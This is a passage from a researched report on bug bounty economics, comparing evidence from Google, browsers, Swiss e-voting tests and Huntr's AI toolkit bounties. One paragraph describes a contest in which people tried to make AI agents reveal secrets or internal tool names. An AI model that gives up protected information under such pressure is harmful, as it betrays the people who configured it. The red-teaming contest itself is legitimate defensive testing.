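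The last step is to tell users. The maintainers can publish an advisory and request a CVE number, but GitHub alerts the projects that depend on the code only after its staff have reviewed the advisory. In September 2023, Ayala and colleagues counted 197,609 unreviewed advisories on GitHub, at least 63,852 of them with CVE numbers. They also found 47 vulnerabilities that had CVE numbers but were missing from the National Vulnerability Database. A user who relied on GitHub's alerts or on that database could have kept running flawed code after the fix was ready.

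### When a search is worth the hunter's time

Before any of this happens, the hunter has to decide whether to search. On money alone, a search is worthwhile if

p × R > C,

where p is the chance of sending a valid report before anyone else does, R is the reward and C is the cost of the effort. Suppose a search takes 40 hours, the hunter values an hour at $50, and the reward is $5,000. The cost is $2,000, so the hunter needs a chance better than 40%.

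Suppose the hunter has a 60% chance of finding a valid bug and an 80% chance that nobody else has reported it. The chance of both is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, which is enough. The table shows what happens if half of all valid finds are duplicates, and if payment takes so long that the hunter values it at a fifth less.

| Situation | Chance of a valid, first report | Value of the reward | Expected payoff | After the $2,000 cost |
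|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few duplicates, quick payment | 48% | $5,000 | $2,400 | +$400 |
| Half of finds are duplicates | 30% | $5,000 | $1,500 | −$500 |
| Slow payment | 48% | $4,000 | $1,920 | −$80 |
| Both | 30% | $4,000 | $1,200 | −$800 |

With that many duplicates, the sponsor would have to offer more than $6,667 to attract the same hunter. Delays also cause duplicates, because other hunters can keep finding a flaw until someone fixes it. Six of Akgul and colleagues' interviewees linked delays to duplicates.

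Oyama and colleagues work with a fuller version, in which attackers compete with hunters for the same severe flaws. An expert hunter's payoff is

K × P × (reward + reputation) − ½ × c × effort²,

where K is the chance that the released software contains a severe flaw, P is the chance of reaching it first, and c sets how costly effort is. Since effort is squared, working twice as hard costs four times as much. Hunters take part only if this payoff covers the trouble of complying with the platform's rules, such as deposits and compulsory demonstrations.

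In the researchers' main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert hunters from about 26 to 9. Attackers never file reports, so the rules do not slow them down, and they reach more of the flaws first. A sponsor that keeps its rewards fixed gains from the rules only if it saves more on handling reports than it loses to the extra damage. This result comes from a model, and nobody has measured the quantities that determine when the rules start to benefit the sponsor.

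Money matters most to hunters, but they also value learning and enjoyment. Akgul and colleagues asked 159 hunters to rate the benefits of bounties and estimated a weight for each benefit: 0.191 for money, 0.170 for learning, 0.140 for enjoyment and only 0.048 for reputation. The estimated chance that a hunter puts one benefit ahead of another is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights. A hunter would therefore put money ahead of reputation about 80% of the time (0.191 / 0.239), but ahead of learning only 53% of the time. Slow or missing replies annoyed hunters most, followed by disappointing decisions such as a lowered severity rating. Only 12 hunters reported earning $75,000 or more a year from bounties. The survey dates from around 2020, before AI tools changed how people hunt for bugs.

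### What happened when Google tripled its top reward

If the formula is roughly right, a higher reward should bring in more reports, especially of flaws that take a lot of work to find. Google's main programme provided a good test in July 2024, when the company raised rewards that had barely changed since 2013. The top reward went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards in the lowest tier stayed the same.

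Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied reports from January 2023 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 957 bugs from 487 researchers. They left out bugs from special grants and events. For comparison, they used 367 bugs from 199 researchers in two other Google programmes, one for abuse of its services and one for open-source software. Neither programme had changed its reward tables.

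After rewards rose, the main programme received an average of 48.3 bugs a month, up 37% from 35.4. This does not show that the higher rewards caused the increase, because reports might have been growing anyway. The researchers therefore used a regression discontinuity design. They fitted one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months from July onwards, then measured the gap between the lines at July. If reports had simply grown by one a month throughout, the later average would be higher, but there would be no gap between the lines.

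For all bugs together, the gap was about ten a month, which is not statistically significant because the 95% confidence interval, from −8 to 28, includes zero. The results for the more valuable bugs were different. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the true gap were zero. Researchers conventionally call a gap significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

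| Kind of bug | Rise in the monthly average | Gap at July 2024 | p-value of the gap | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.9 | 10.1 | 0.27 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 5.5 | 6.3 | 0.42 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0.067 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Highest-impact tier | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.028 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

"High merit" means Google's reviewers singled out the report for exceptional quality. Google received 1.50 high-merit bugs a month before the rise and 4.67 after it. A bug's tier depends on the system it affects, and the highest tier covers systems where a flaw could have global impact. The difference was statistically significant only in this tier.

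Elasticity measures how strongly bug reports respond to rewards. It is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward Google paid. For severe bugs, the number rose by 55% and the average reward by 230%, so the elasticity is 55 / 230 = 0.24. For high-merit bugs it is 211 / 157 = 1.34, so their number grew by a larger percentage than the average reward. The response was clearly strong in the highest tier, but that tier had so few bugs that the true elasticity could be anywhere from about 2 to 32.

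When the number of bugs reported responds only weakly to the reward, each additional bug is expensive. Google's average payment for a severe bug rose from $2,292 to $7,558 after it raised its rewards, and it paid the higher rates for all severe bugs, not just the additional ones. Even if the higher rewards caused the whole increase in severe bug reports, each additional severe bug cost about $17,000, which may still be cheap compared with a serious break-in.

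With higher rewards, about as many newcomers joined each month as before, but a few of them were unusually productive, and hunters already in the programme found more of the valuable bugs. The share of bugs in a middle tier fell by half, which suggests that people moved to better-paid work.

Google launched a separate programme for its cloud products in October 2024. When the researchers removed cloud bugs from the data, the overall increase disappeared, but the increase in top-tier and high-merit bugs remained. Google also redrew the tiers in its price table at the time of the rise, so some of the increase in top-tier bugs may come from relabelling. The comparison programmes saw no significant change for any kind of bug, which makes a general increase in bug hunting a less likely explanation. In late 2025 the number of top-tier and high-merit bugs seemed to taper off, perhaps because hunters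 had found the easier ones. The study counts the bugs Google received, so it does not show how many remained or whether Google's own staff would have found the same ones.

### What the payment rule selects for

A bounty pays for a result, and the hunter bears the cost of getting it. Bounties therefore favour defects that one person can find and demonstrate quickly. Suppose a path traversal flaw takes 20 hours of work, the hunter's time is worth $50 an hour, and there is an even chance of a $3,000 reward. The expected payoff is $1,500 against a cost of $1,000. If a silent error in a gradient takes 200 hours, because the hunter first has to work out the right answer, the reward would have to exceed $20,000 for the hunter to expect a profit at the same odds. Under its open-source rules, Google pays for product flaws that substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of user data, so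 this error would probably earn nothing.

Most of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed chose programmes whose technology they already knew, because they find bugs faster there. Few people know all the layers of PyTorch's code, and a hunter who spends weeks learning them is not paid for that time.

The Google study suggests that a sponsor can counter this tendency, because higher rewards moved hunters towards harder bugs, though only towards bugs listed in the price table.

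### Paying for wrong results

A bounty can cover errors that have nothing to do with security. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has long offered $2.56 to the first person to report an error in one of his books, including historical and typographical errors. For bugs in TeX, his typesetting program, he doubled the reward every year until it reached $327.68. The finder does not have to show that anyone could exploit the mistake. Many recipients framed their cheques instead of cashing them, so the reward was largely honour, which the hunters in the survey ranked near the bottom.

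Knuth's offer has advantages that a bounty for an AI toolkit would lack. He wrote the work himself, so he can judge what counts as an error. He also stopped adding features to TeX, so the number of bugs could shrink as he fixed them. PyTorch's developers keep adding code, and often nobody knows the correct output of a calculation.

OpenAI faced a similar difficulty with AI models when it opened its bounty in 2023. It excluded model safety problems because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. The journalist Tom Quinn reports that OpenAI has since started a separate Safety Bug Bounty, which pays up to $7,500 for some failures outside conventional security, such as a model that performs harmful actions at scale. That programme concerns how OpenAI's products behave and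 would not cover an arithmetic error in a toolkit, but it shows that a sponsor can write rules for harm that involves no conventional security flaw.

A toolkit's maintainers could pay hunters for showing that its code breaks a rule that correct code must obey, even where nobody knows the correct output. For example, a hunter could have demonstrated the gradient-accumulation error in Transformers with a short script that split the same batch in two ways and compared the losses. The maintainers would have to state in advance how large a difference they accept, or triagers would spend their time arguing about rounding. The bounty would also miss any error for which nobody had thought of a rule.

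A finder's reward might not have helped much in that case, because the first repair came three years after the discovery. The money would have been better spent on the repair, as in Google's Patch Rewards programme, which pays people for improving the security of its open-source code.

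## Whether bounties left fewer defects in other software

Sponsors of bug bounties usually publish how many reports they accepted and how much they paid. They can't as easily tell whether the software had fewer defects afterwards, because someone would have to find out what the hunters missed. The best evidence comes from web browsers and a Swiss voting system.

### Browsers

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, studied three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 bounties (roughly $1,160 each) and Mozilla about $570,000 for 190 (roughly $3,000 each). Bounty hunters had found 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. SecurityWeek gives the daily cost as $485 for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, when hiring one developer cost about $500 a day.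 One extra developer would hardly have found a quarter of a browser's vulnerabilities, so both programmes look cheap, though these sums seem to exclude the cost of staff who checked the reports. Sridhar and Ng (2021), using data from HackerOne, where Ng worked, also concluded that bounties are cost-effective for companies of all types.

A low price per vulnerability doesn't mean that few remain. Google and Mozilla spent almost the same amount on bounties, yet Firefox had far more critical vulnerabilities. Finifter and colleagues attribute this to a difference in design. Chrome ran the code that handles web pages in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, so an attacker who took over that code could do less damage. According to Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), Mozilla is now giving Firefox's graphics code its own sandboxed process on every operating system, and flaws in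 that code no longer earn the top reward. Fewer of its defects will be critical, though it may have as many as before.

The same update limits rewards to reports that include a simple, reproducible test case. It also gives Mozilla's automated tools seven days to find a new flaw before an outsider can claim it, because some bounty hunters had been trying to report flaws before the tools found them. If Mozilla pays for fewer Firefox reports in 2026, the new rules may be the reason.

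Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, came closer to measuring the defects that remained. They collected 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox. They counted how often more than one person reported the same flaw, which should happen more often if the flaw is easy to find. In released versions, more than one person reported 8.6% of Chromium's vulnerabilities and 9.3% of Firefox's.

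In Firefox's development versions, which mainly testers use, the figure was 12.4%, although fewer outsiders reported flaws there. Developers also took longer to patch those flaws, which left more time for duplicates. In Chromium's development versions the figure was only 4.3%, but fewer outsiders reported flaws there (198, compared with 1,297 for released versions) and developers patched the flaws faster (in 12 days on average, compared with 81). Atefi and colleagues conclude that people find many of the easy flaws before release, which makes attackers' work harder. Bounty hunters deserve only part of the credit, since nearly four fifths of outsiders' Chromium reports concerned released versions.

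Outsiders also found different kinds of flaws from staff. In Chromium, staff most often reported code that reads or writes beyond the end of a memory buffer, while outsiders most often reported code that uses memory after the program has released it. A bounty can therefore find flaws that a larger internal team might miss. Attackers exploited a different mix of flaws from those either group reported. The Firefox component with the most exploited flaws was XPConnect, which outsiders rarely reported on. However, the researchers knew of only 18 exploited flaws in Firefox and 37 in Chromium, so this may be chance.

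The researchers had no browser without a bounty to compare against. They could show that hunters found flaws that staff had missed, but not how many flaws the browsers would have had if Google and Mozilla had spent the bounty money on staff instead.

### Government programmes

In April and May 2016 the US Department of Defense ran Hack the Pentagon, the federal government's first bug bounty, on a few public websites. More than 1,400 people registered. The department confirmed 138 vulnerabilities and spent about $150,000, around half of it on rewards.

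From January 2019 the European Commission paid for bounties on about 15 open-source programs that European institutions use, including the VLC media player and the KeePass password manager. In a later round it paid hunters 20% more if they also supplied a fix. Switzerland's bounty for its electronic identity system had uncovered 12 confirmed vulnerabilities by April 2026, one of them of high severity, according to the Swiss Confederation's *swiyu bug bounty programme now open to the public* (2026).

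Only 8.9% of the 4,033 open-source bounty reports that Ayala and colleagues collected were rated critical, and 34.4% were rated high. These figures don't measure how many defects the bounty hunters missed.

### The Swiss voting test

In 2019, bug bounty hunters attacked a Swiss online voting system while cryptographers independently read its code. Several cantons had let some citizens vote online for years, and Swiss Post wanted to offer a new version of its system to all voters in those cantons. Federal rules required Swiss Post to publish the source code, and the federal and cantonal governments also insisted on a public test with rewards.

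The test ran from 25 February to 24 March. Rewards ranged from CHF 100 to CHF 50,000, and public money covered CHF 250,000 of the costs. Participants could attack Swiss Post's voting infrastructure but not voters' computers, and they were not allowed to overload the system or trick staff. Swiss Post's press release *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) describes attacks by around 3,200 experts, but the Swiss Federal Chancellery's final report, *Vote électronique* (2019), shows that 3,186 people registered and only 80 of them filed reports. The organisers accepted 16 of the 173 reports, all of them about minor departures from good practice, and Swiss Post paid CHF 2,000 in total. Nobody broke in, changed a vote or found out how anyone had voted.

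Meanwhile, people who read the source code found three serious flaws. Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) published one of them in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* on 12 March, while the test was still running. They had not enrolled in the test, and they worked from an unofficial copy of the code.

Their flaw concerned how the system keeps votes secret. A chain of servers shuffles the encrypted votes before anyone reads them, and each server must prove that it passed on the same votes it received. As part of the proof, the server commits to a number a by publishing the value Hʳ × Gᵃ, where G and H are public numbers and r is a random number that hides a. Publishing this value should prevent the server from changing the number later.

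This works only if the server doesn't know how G relates to H. Suppose it knows that G = H³. With a = 5 and r = 2, it publishes H² × H¹⁵ = H¹⁷. It can later claim that a was 4 and r was 5, because H⁵ × H¹² is also H¹⁷.

In Swiss Post's code, the server made G and H by raising a known number to random powers. A dishonest operator could keep those powers, use them to work out how G and H were related, swap votes and still produce a proof that passed every check. The fix is to derive G and H by a public method that creates no such secret.

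An outsider attacking the website was unlikely to notice this flaw, because only someone who controls a shuffling server can exploit it. Someone reading the code could see it in a few lines, but only if they knew what the proof assumed. Scytl, which supplied the software, had a formal proof that the system was secure, but that proof assumed the shuffling step was secure.

On 25 March, Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) showed in *How not to prove your election outcome* that a server could also give a false proof of how it had decrypted a vote. A later paper with the same main title, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, describes an attack in which a voter's computer submits a nonsense vote but shows the voter the correct confirmation codes. The older version of the system, which four cantons had used since 2016, had the same weakness. Swiss Post said that officials would have noticed such invalid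 votes during the count, and that nobody had manipulated earlier elections. It withdrew the system from the vote of 19 May.

The three flaws were outside the scope of the test because the researchers had not demonstrated them by attacking the system. Swiss Post later paid Lewis, Pereira and Teague CHF 2,500, according to a list kept by the University of Fribourg. That is more than it paid for all the findings in the test combined. Swiss Post also admitted that someone had already identified the shuffling flaw in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it, according to Swissinfo's *Hackers uncover 'significant' flaw in Swiss Post e-voting*.

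This case shows that four weeks of attacks by motivated outsiders can leave the most serious defects in place. It does not prove that reading code always works better than a bounty. The Federal Chancellery suspects that publicity about the test encouraged people to read the code. The test also paid for attacks on a running system, so it is unsurprising that it found no cryptographic defects.

Swiss Post later ran a bounty that included the source code, with a top reward of €230,000. The table draws on Swiss Post's *Results from the private bug bounty programme*, its *Results from the 2025 public intrusion test* (2025) and its *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025).

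| Round | Reports | Accepted | Still under review | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private bounty, 2021 | 39 | 9 | 3 | €49,450 |
| Public attack test, July–August 2025 | 26 | 16, as informative | 0 | €500 |
| Public bounty, July–September 2025 | 103 | 5 | 14 | €4,500 |

In the private round, €47,500 of the money seems to have gone to two reports about cryptography, so some hunters will evidently study difficult code if the sponsor pays for it. But in October 2021, about a month after Swiss Post opened the bounty to everyone, its staff found another high-severity flaw in the cryptography by following up an analysis by Teague, Pereira and Haines. According to Swiss Post's *New findings from the public verification*, these three were working as independent experts for the federal government, not as bounty hunters.

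### A model of the remaining defects

A simple model shows how new defects and fixes balance. Suppose developers add a new defects a year, each existing defect has a chance d of being found in any year, and developers fix a share q of those found. A stock of S defects then grows by a each year and shrinks by q × d × S. It stops changing when these are equal, so

S = a / (q × d).

The table assumes 20 new defects a year.

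| Situation | d | q | Defects remaining | Found each year | Fixed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.9 | 111 | 22 | 20 |
| Twice the chance of finding each defect | 0.4 | 0.9 | 56 | 22 | 20 |
| The same, but developers fix only half | 0.4 | 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 20 |

In the long run, better searching cuts the number of remaining defects from 111 to 56, but only to 100 if developers can't keep up with the reports. The number found each year is a poor guide to how many remain. Hunters find 22 a year whether 111 or 56 remain, and they find more than that when developers can't keep up and 100 remain.

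The change also takes time. After the chance of finding each defect doubles, hunters find 44 defects in the first year, 36 in the second, 31 in the third, and eventually 22 a year again. A successful bounty should therefore produce a surge of reports followed by a decline. Google saw a similar pattern after tripling its top reward.

The model assumes that a, d and q stay constant, that people keep searching equally hard, and that every fix works and introduces no new defect. But *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI is changing vulnerability research, cites a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely. The model also leaves out defects that disappear because developers delete or rewrite the code for other reasons.

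The least realistic assumption is that every defect is equally easy to find. Suppose 10 of the 20 new defects each year are easy, with a 50% yearly chance of discovery, and the other 10 are hard, with a 2% chance. If developers fix 90% of the defects people find, the software would eventually contain about 22 easy defects and 556 hard ones, although the hard ones would take decades to build up. A bounty that finds every easy defect within a year would remove only 11 of these 578. If the hard defects include the critical ones, as in the Swiss case, users would be little safer.

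### Evidence that the supply runs down

Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether finding vulnerabilities leaves fewer to find. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for signs that software got better as people found and patched its flaws. He could not rule out that people kept finding vulnerabilities at a constant rate for many years. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) summarised this as little or no depletion, which slightly overstates the result because he could have missed a slow decline.

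If he was right, patching might even do harm, because a patch can show attackers where to look in software that users have not yet updated. The benefit of patching a flaw depends on how likely an attacker was to find it anyway. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) found that different people had independently discovered nearly 8% of the vulnerabilities in a set of Microsoft's security bulletins. That was only 14 vulnerabilities, but Atefi and colleagues later found similar rates in thousands of browser reports.

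Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* found clearer evidence of depletion in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their own code. Over seven and a half years, people reported fewer and fewer vulnerabilities in the code that had been there at the start. The decline began later and was slower than Ozment's earlier work had predicted. Conditions also favoured depletion, because 61% of the lines in the latest version had not changed since the study began. In a fast-growing toolkit like PyTorch, new code would be more likely to replace the vulnerabilities that were found and fixed.

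Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* Both became more secure, but the researchers warn that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. The improvement probably came from finding and fixing defects rather than adding fewer. Firefox had a bounty for all nine years, so this is some of the best evidence in favour of bounties. However, Firefox also had a security team and automated testing, and nobody has separated their effects from the bounty's.

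All these counts depend on effort as well as on the number of defects. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people who fixed vulnerabilities in Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A drop in fixes could therefore mean either that fewer vulnerabilities remain or that fewer people are working on them.

Researchers can also measure how long vulnerabilities survive. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated that vulnerabilities in open-source projects last about four years on average, from roughly two years in Chromium to seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The model gives an average lifetime of 1 / (q × d), so the remaining stock is the number of new defects a year multiplied by their average lifetime. With 20 new vulnerabilities a year, about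 40 would remain at Chromium's average lifetime and 140 at OpenSSL's. These are underestimates, because researchers can measure lifetimes only for vulnerabilities that someone has found.

The defects' lifetimes were roughly what a constant yearly chance of removal would produce, which supports the model. Chromium's shorter lifetimes are consistent with bounties helping, but Google's own heavy searching for defects in Chromium could also explain them.

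Some vulnerabilities are much harder to find. Lbath and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation estimate that other people discover only about 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities each year. If every defect in the model had that chance of being found each year, and 90% of those found were fixed, about 390 would remain. However, anyone who keeps a vulnerability secret for later use has reason to choose one that others are unlikely to find, so 5.7% is probably too low for vulnerabilities in general. It is also not directly comparable with the browser figures, because a duplicate browser report had to arrive before the fix, usually within a few months.

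### The surge of 2026

New CVE records increased as AI search tools spread. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly number nearly quadrupled, from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. The share with high or critical CVSS scores was 46% in 2025 and 56% in July to October 2026.

The age of the flaws shows that better searching explains at least part of the rise. From July to October 2026, people reported severe bugs that were at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. These bugs were already in the code, so people must have started searching harder or with better tools. Something similar happened with OpenSSL after the Heartbleed flaw of 2014. Its developers became far more active and found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016, which made its record look worse even though the software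 was improving.

Worse new code may also have contributed. Lbath and colleagues knew the age of most Linux kernel bugs but of only 2 to 3% of other bugs. Among bugs of known age, the share of old ones rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points, so reports of younger bugs must have risen steeply too.

Bounty hunters were probably not the main cause of the surge. Records that software vendors and projects issued for their own products rose 2.8-fold, while those from third parties, including researchers and bounty programmes, rose 1.6-fold. From 2022 until then, third parties' records had grown faster. Lbath and colleagues infer that owners who search their own code have gained most from AI so far. Newcomers gained too, since 70% of the credits in 2026 went to people or organisations that had never received one.

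Some experts expect the surge to end once AI has searched all the existing code. Lbath and colleagues found no sign of exhaustion so far, but ten months is a short time in which to detect it. In the model, when the chance of finding each defect doubles, the stock of defects takes about a year and a half to get halfway to its new level. If the tools keep improving in the meantime, the number of reports can keep rising even while the stock shrinks. Maintainers have also fixed only a small share of the defects that some AI programmes reported in bulk.

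Better tools also help attackers. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Two people may now find the same vulnerability more often than old estimates suggest, which would make a quick fix more valuable than it used to be.

### Estimating what remains from two searches

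The overlap between two independent searches can also give an actual number. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 40 defects and another finds 30, of which 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the defects, its 30 finds imply a total of

40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different defects, so about 42 of an estimated 100 remain. The estimated total is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. It would be 150 with 8 defects in common and 75 with 16.

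The estimate is also likely to be too low, because both teams tend to find the same easy defects. Suppose the code also contains 100 silent defects that neither team can detect. The teams' lists and the estimate of 100 would not change, but the true total would be 200. Two groups of bounty hunters working under the same rules would miss many of the same defects, since neither is paid for defects outside the scope.

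The estimate can also be too high if the teams look for different things, as Chromium's staff and outside hunters did. Bounty records make this worse, because a hunter who suspects that someone has already reported a flaw may not send it in, and nobody can find a flaw again once developers have fixed it. A fair comparison needs two teams that search the same version of the code for the same kinds of defect, each keeping a complete list without seeing the other's.

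Even then, the estimate covers only defects that at least one of the teams could have found. If Swiss Post had hired a second group to attack its voting system in March 2019, that group might have reported most of the same 16 minor problems. The overlap would have suggested that almost no defects remained, even though the source code still contained three serious flaws.

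## Bounties for open-source AI toolkits

From 2023 until mid-2026, bug hunters seeking payment for a flaw in an open-source AI toolkit usually reported it to Huntr. The platform paid hunters for valid reports and maintainers for fixes, so a project without its own budget could still have a bounty. Huntr has since stopped accepting these reports, but its record is the closest thing to a test of whether bounties work for this kind of software.

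### From start-up to closure

Adam Nygate founded Huntr in 2020 to pay for vulnerabilities in any open-source project on GitHub. Two years later it was the fifth-largest issuer of CVE numbers in the world, according to Protect AI, a security company that bought it in 2023. Protect AI dropped the projects that had nothing to do with AI and offered higher rewards for the rest. It offered $50,000 in its first contest, which focused on Hugging Face's Transformers library.

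Bounty hunters reported four critical vulnerabilities in MLflow, all of which the developers fixed in version 2.9.2, according to OODA Loop. SC Media's *AI bug bounty program yields 34 flaws in open-source tools* describes a batch that included two critical flaws in Lunary, a toolkit for AI developers, and one in a graphical interface for ChatGPT. SecurityWeek's *Easily Exploitable Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Open Source AI/ML Tools* covers another batch of 32 flaws, a dozen of them critical. A hunter named Mevlüt Akçam discovered that a malformed model file could run code as soon as someone loaded it in Keras, a library for building neural networks, according to the Palo Alto Networks blog.

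Palo Alto Networks bought Huntr in July 2025. On 30 June 2026 the platform stopped accepting reports on open-source code, and a month later it froze the reports still in its queue. Huntr promised to keep those reports private and said it would not pay for them. Keeping them private withholds the details from attackers, but any real flaws they describe may still be in the code.

Huntr said it wanted to relieve maintainers of triage. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, had had enough of that work and refused to take any more reports from the platform. In *huntr.com discontinued*, Apache complains that the number of reports had risen sharply while their quality had plummeted, perhaps because other bounties had closed or because more hunters were using language models. Hunters can still report flaws to Apache directly, but it pays no bounty.

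Huntr now runs contests such as *Inside Job* (2026), in which people competed for $15,000 by getting three AI agents to reveal a secret or the names of their internal tools. Contestants had to type every attack by hand. The agents ran in simulations that Huntr controlled, so a winning attack would not normally expose a defect in anyone's toolkit.

Huntr kept its bounty for model files. The bounty covers every format and pays up to $1,500 for flaws in pickle files and $3,000 for flaws in others, according to Huntr's *New top bounty*, although another Huntr page gives a maximum of $4,000. When the programme began, Huntr could not promise CVE numbers or publication dates. Under Huntr's *Participation Terms*, hunters hand over ownership of their reports to Palo Alto Networks and agree not to disclose them to anyone else. The company may pass a report to the toolkit's maintainers, but these terms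 do not require it to. Palo Alto Networks also sells a product that protects AI systems, so it could use a report to protect its customers before other users have a fix.

### What 6,427 reports contained

*Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025), a conference poster, is the largest study of Huntr's reports. It covers 6,427 reports and compares those on AI projects with the rest. Of the AI vulnerabilities, 48.6% were high severity and 23.6% were critical, a total of 72.2%. The figure for the whole National Vulnerability Database in 2022 was 24.6%.

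AI software may not be as unusual as this suggests. Feng and colleagues chose their 240 Huntr reports to match the severity levels in a larger collection from 2020 to March 2024. For most of that time, the platform accepted reports on any kind of software. Exactly half of the 240 were high or critical. Roughly half of the gap between 24.6% and 72.2% therefore seems to come from which bugs bounty hunters choose to report, or from how they and the maintainers score those bugs.

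The weaknesses were also familiar:

| Weakness | Share of AI vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Path traversal | 11.3% |
| Faulty access control | 7.6% |
| Denial of service | 5.9% |
| Running operating-system commands that an attacker supplies | 5.5% |
| Storing an attacker's script in a web page that others open | 4.2% |

These five make up only about a third of the total, but none is specific to machine learning. A bounty hunter with experience of ordinary web applications could look for all of them without knowing how a model works.

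Users did not always hear about the flaws. The National Vulnerability Database was missing 44.4% of the AI vulnerabilities with CVE numbers. Ayala and Garcia attribute this partly to NIST falling behind on new records in 2024.

Maintainers had fixed 50.5% of the AI vulnerabilities, compared with 99.7% of the others. Ayala and Garcia conclude that flaws in AI software are more complex and harder to patch. Ayala makes the same argument in a conference talk, *Highlighting the Uniqueness and Prevalence of OSS AI/ML Vulnerabilities*. The talk does not seem to have led to a full paper, which could have tested the argument, and Garcia's CV (2026) lists none.

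### Are AI flaws harder to patch?

A change in Huntr's rules alone could produce most of this difference. Under Huntr's *Terms of Service*, maintainers usually decided whether a report was valid, so a report they ignored would rarely have counted. Huntr's later guidelines let Huntr decide within 45 days if the maintainers did not respond. Huntr then queued the report for publication 90 days after submission, even if nobody had fixed the flaw.

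Suppose hunters report 100 real flaws. Maintainers read 51 of the reports and fix all 51 flaws, but never open the other 49.

- If only maintainers can validate reports, there are 51 valid reports and the fix rate is 100%.
- If Huntr validates the ignored reports, there are 100 valid reports and the fix rate is 51%.

The flaws are equally hard to fix in both cases, and 49 of them stay in the code. The real figures are very close to these. But Ayala and Garcia do not report how many of the unfixed flaws were in code whose maintainers never answered, so the rules may explain only part of the gap.

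Review times also suggest that Huntr's timetable, more than the difficulty of the flaws, determined when reports closed. Reports on AI projects took 85.7 days on average, just short of 90, and only 3.3% closed in less than a month, compared with about 65% in Ayala's earlier study of open-source bounty reports. But after three months the two groups were almost level, at 84.8% for AI projects and 83% in the earlier study. If AI flaws were simply harder to deal with, the AI reports should still have been behind.

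Huntr also published the two groups of reports in different years, the non-AI ones between September 2021 and September 2023 and the AI ones from then until February 2025. If the researchers checked for fixes at the end of that period, maintainers had had about two years longer to repair the oldest non-AI flaws than the oldest AI ones, and the newest AI flaws had only just become public. The poster also gives the share of non-AI flaws without a patch as 0.03%, but if maintainers fixed 99.7%, it should be 0.3%. This looks like a misplaced decimal point and barely affects the comparison.

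Patches are better evidence of how hard a flaw is to repair. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined flaws in which a program acts on a language model's output. The median correct patch for these changed 43 lines, compared with 14 for other flaws in language-model software. Existing repair methods fixed 25.8% of them on average, which was 10.8% lower than for the other flaws and 15.5% lower than for conventional software. This kind of AI flaw therefore seems harder to repair. The repair rate for the other flaws was close to that for conventional software, and a path traversal flaw in an experiment tracker presumably belongs in that group.

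*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* covers 890 vulnerabilities in other software that AI projects use. Maintainers fixed 68.9% of them before disclosure and another 28% afterwards. Many of those packages are general Python tools, some maintained by large teams, so the sample is not directly comparable to Huntr's. Still, the high repair rate makes it seem unlikely that half the flaws in AI software are too difficult to fix.

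A published vulnerability in one of these projects had a one-in-two chance of still being in the code, and was often published with a working demonstration that an attacker could copy. As the stock model shows, paying more hunters would have done little to change this.

### What maintainers gained, and what it cost them

Most maintainers who received Huntr's reports had not asked for a bounty. In *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review...*, Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2025) asked maintainers about their experience. In the first survey, 51 maintainers listed the benefits and burdens of reviewing reports. In the second, 90 maintainers rated the importance of each item, and the researchers converted the ratings into weights, as Akgul and colleagues had done with hunters' ratings. They also interviewed 17 of the maintainers from the first survey for just under an hour each.

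| | Mentioned by, out of 51 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits** | | |
| Hunters report flaws privately | 4 | 0.155 |
| More people look at the code | 13 | 0.142 |
| Reports are detailed | 8 | 0.138 |
| The project becomes more secure | 33 | 0.124 |
| **Burdens** | | |
| Hunters care about money or CVE numbers, not security | 12 | 0.141 |
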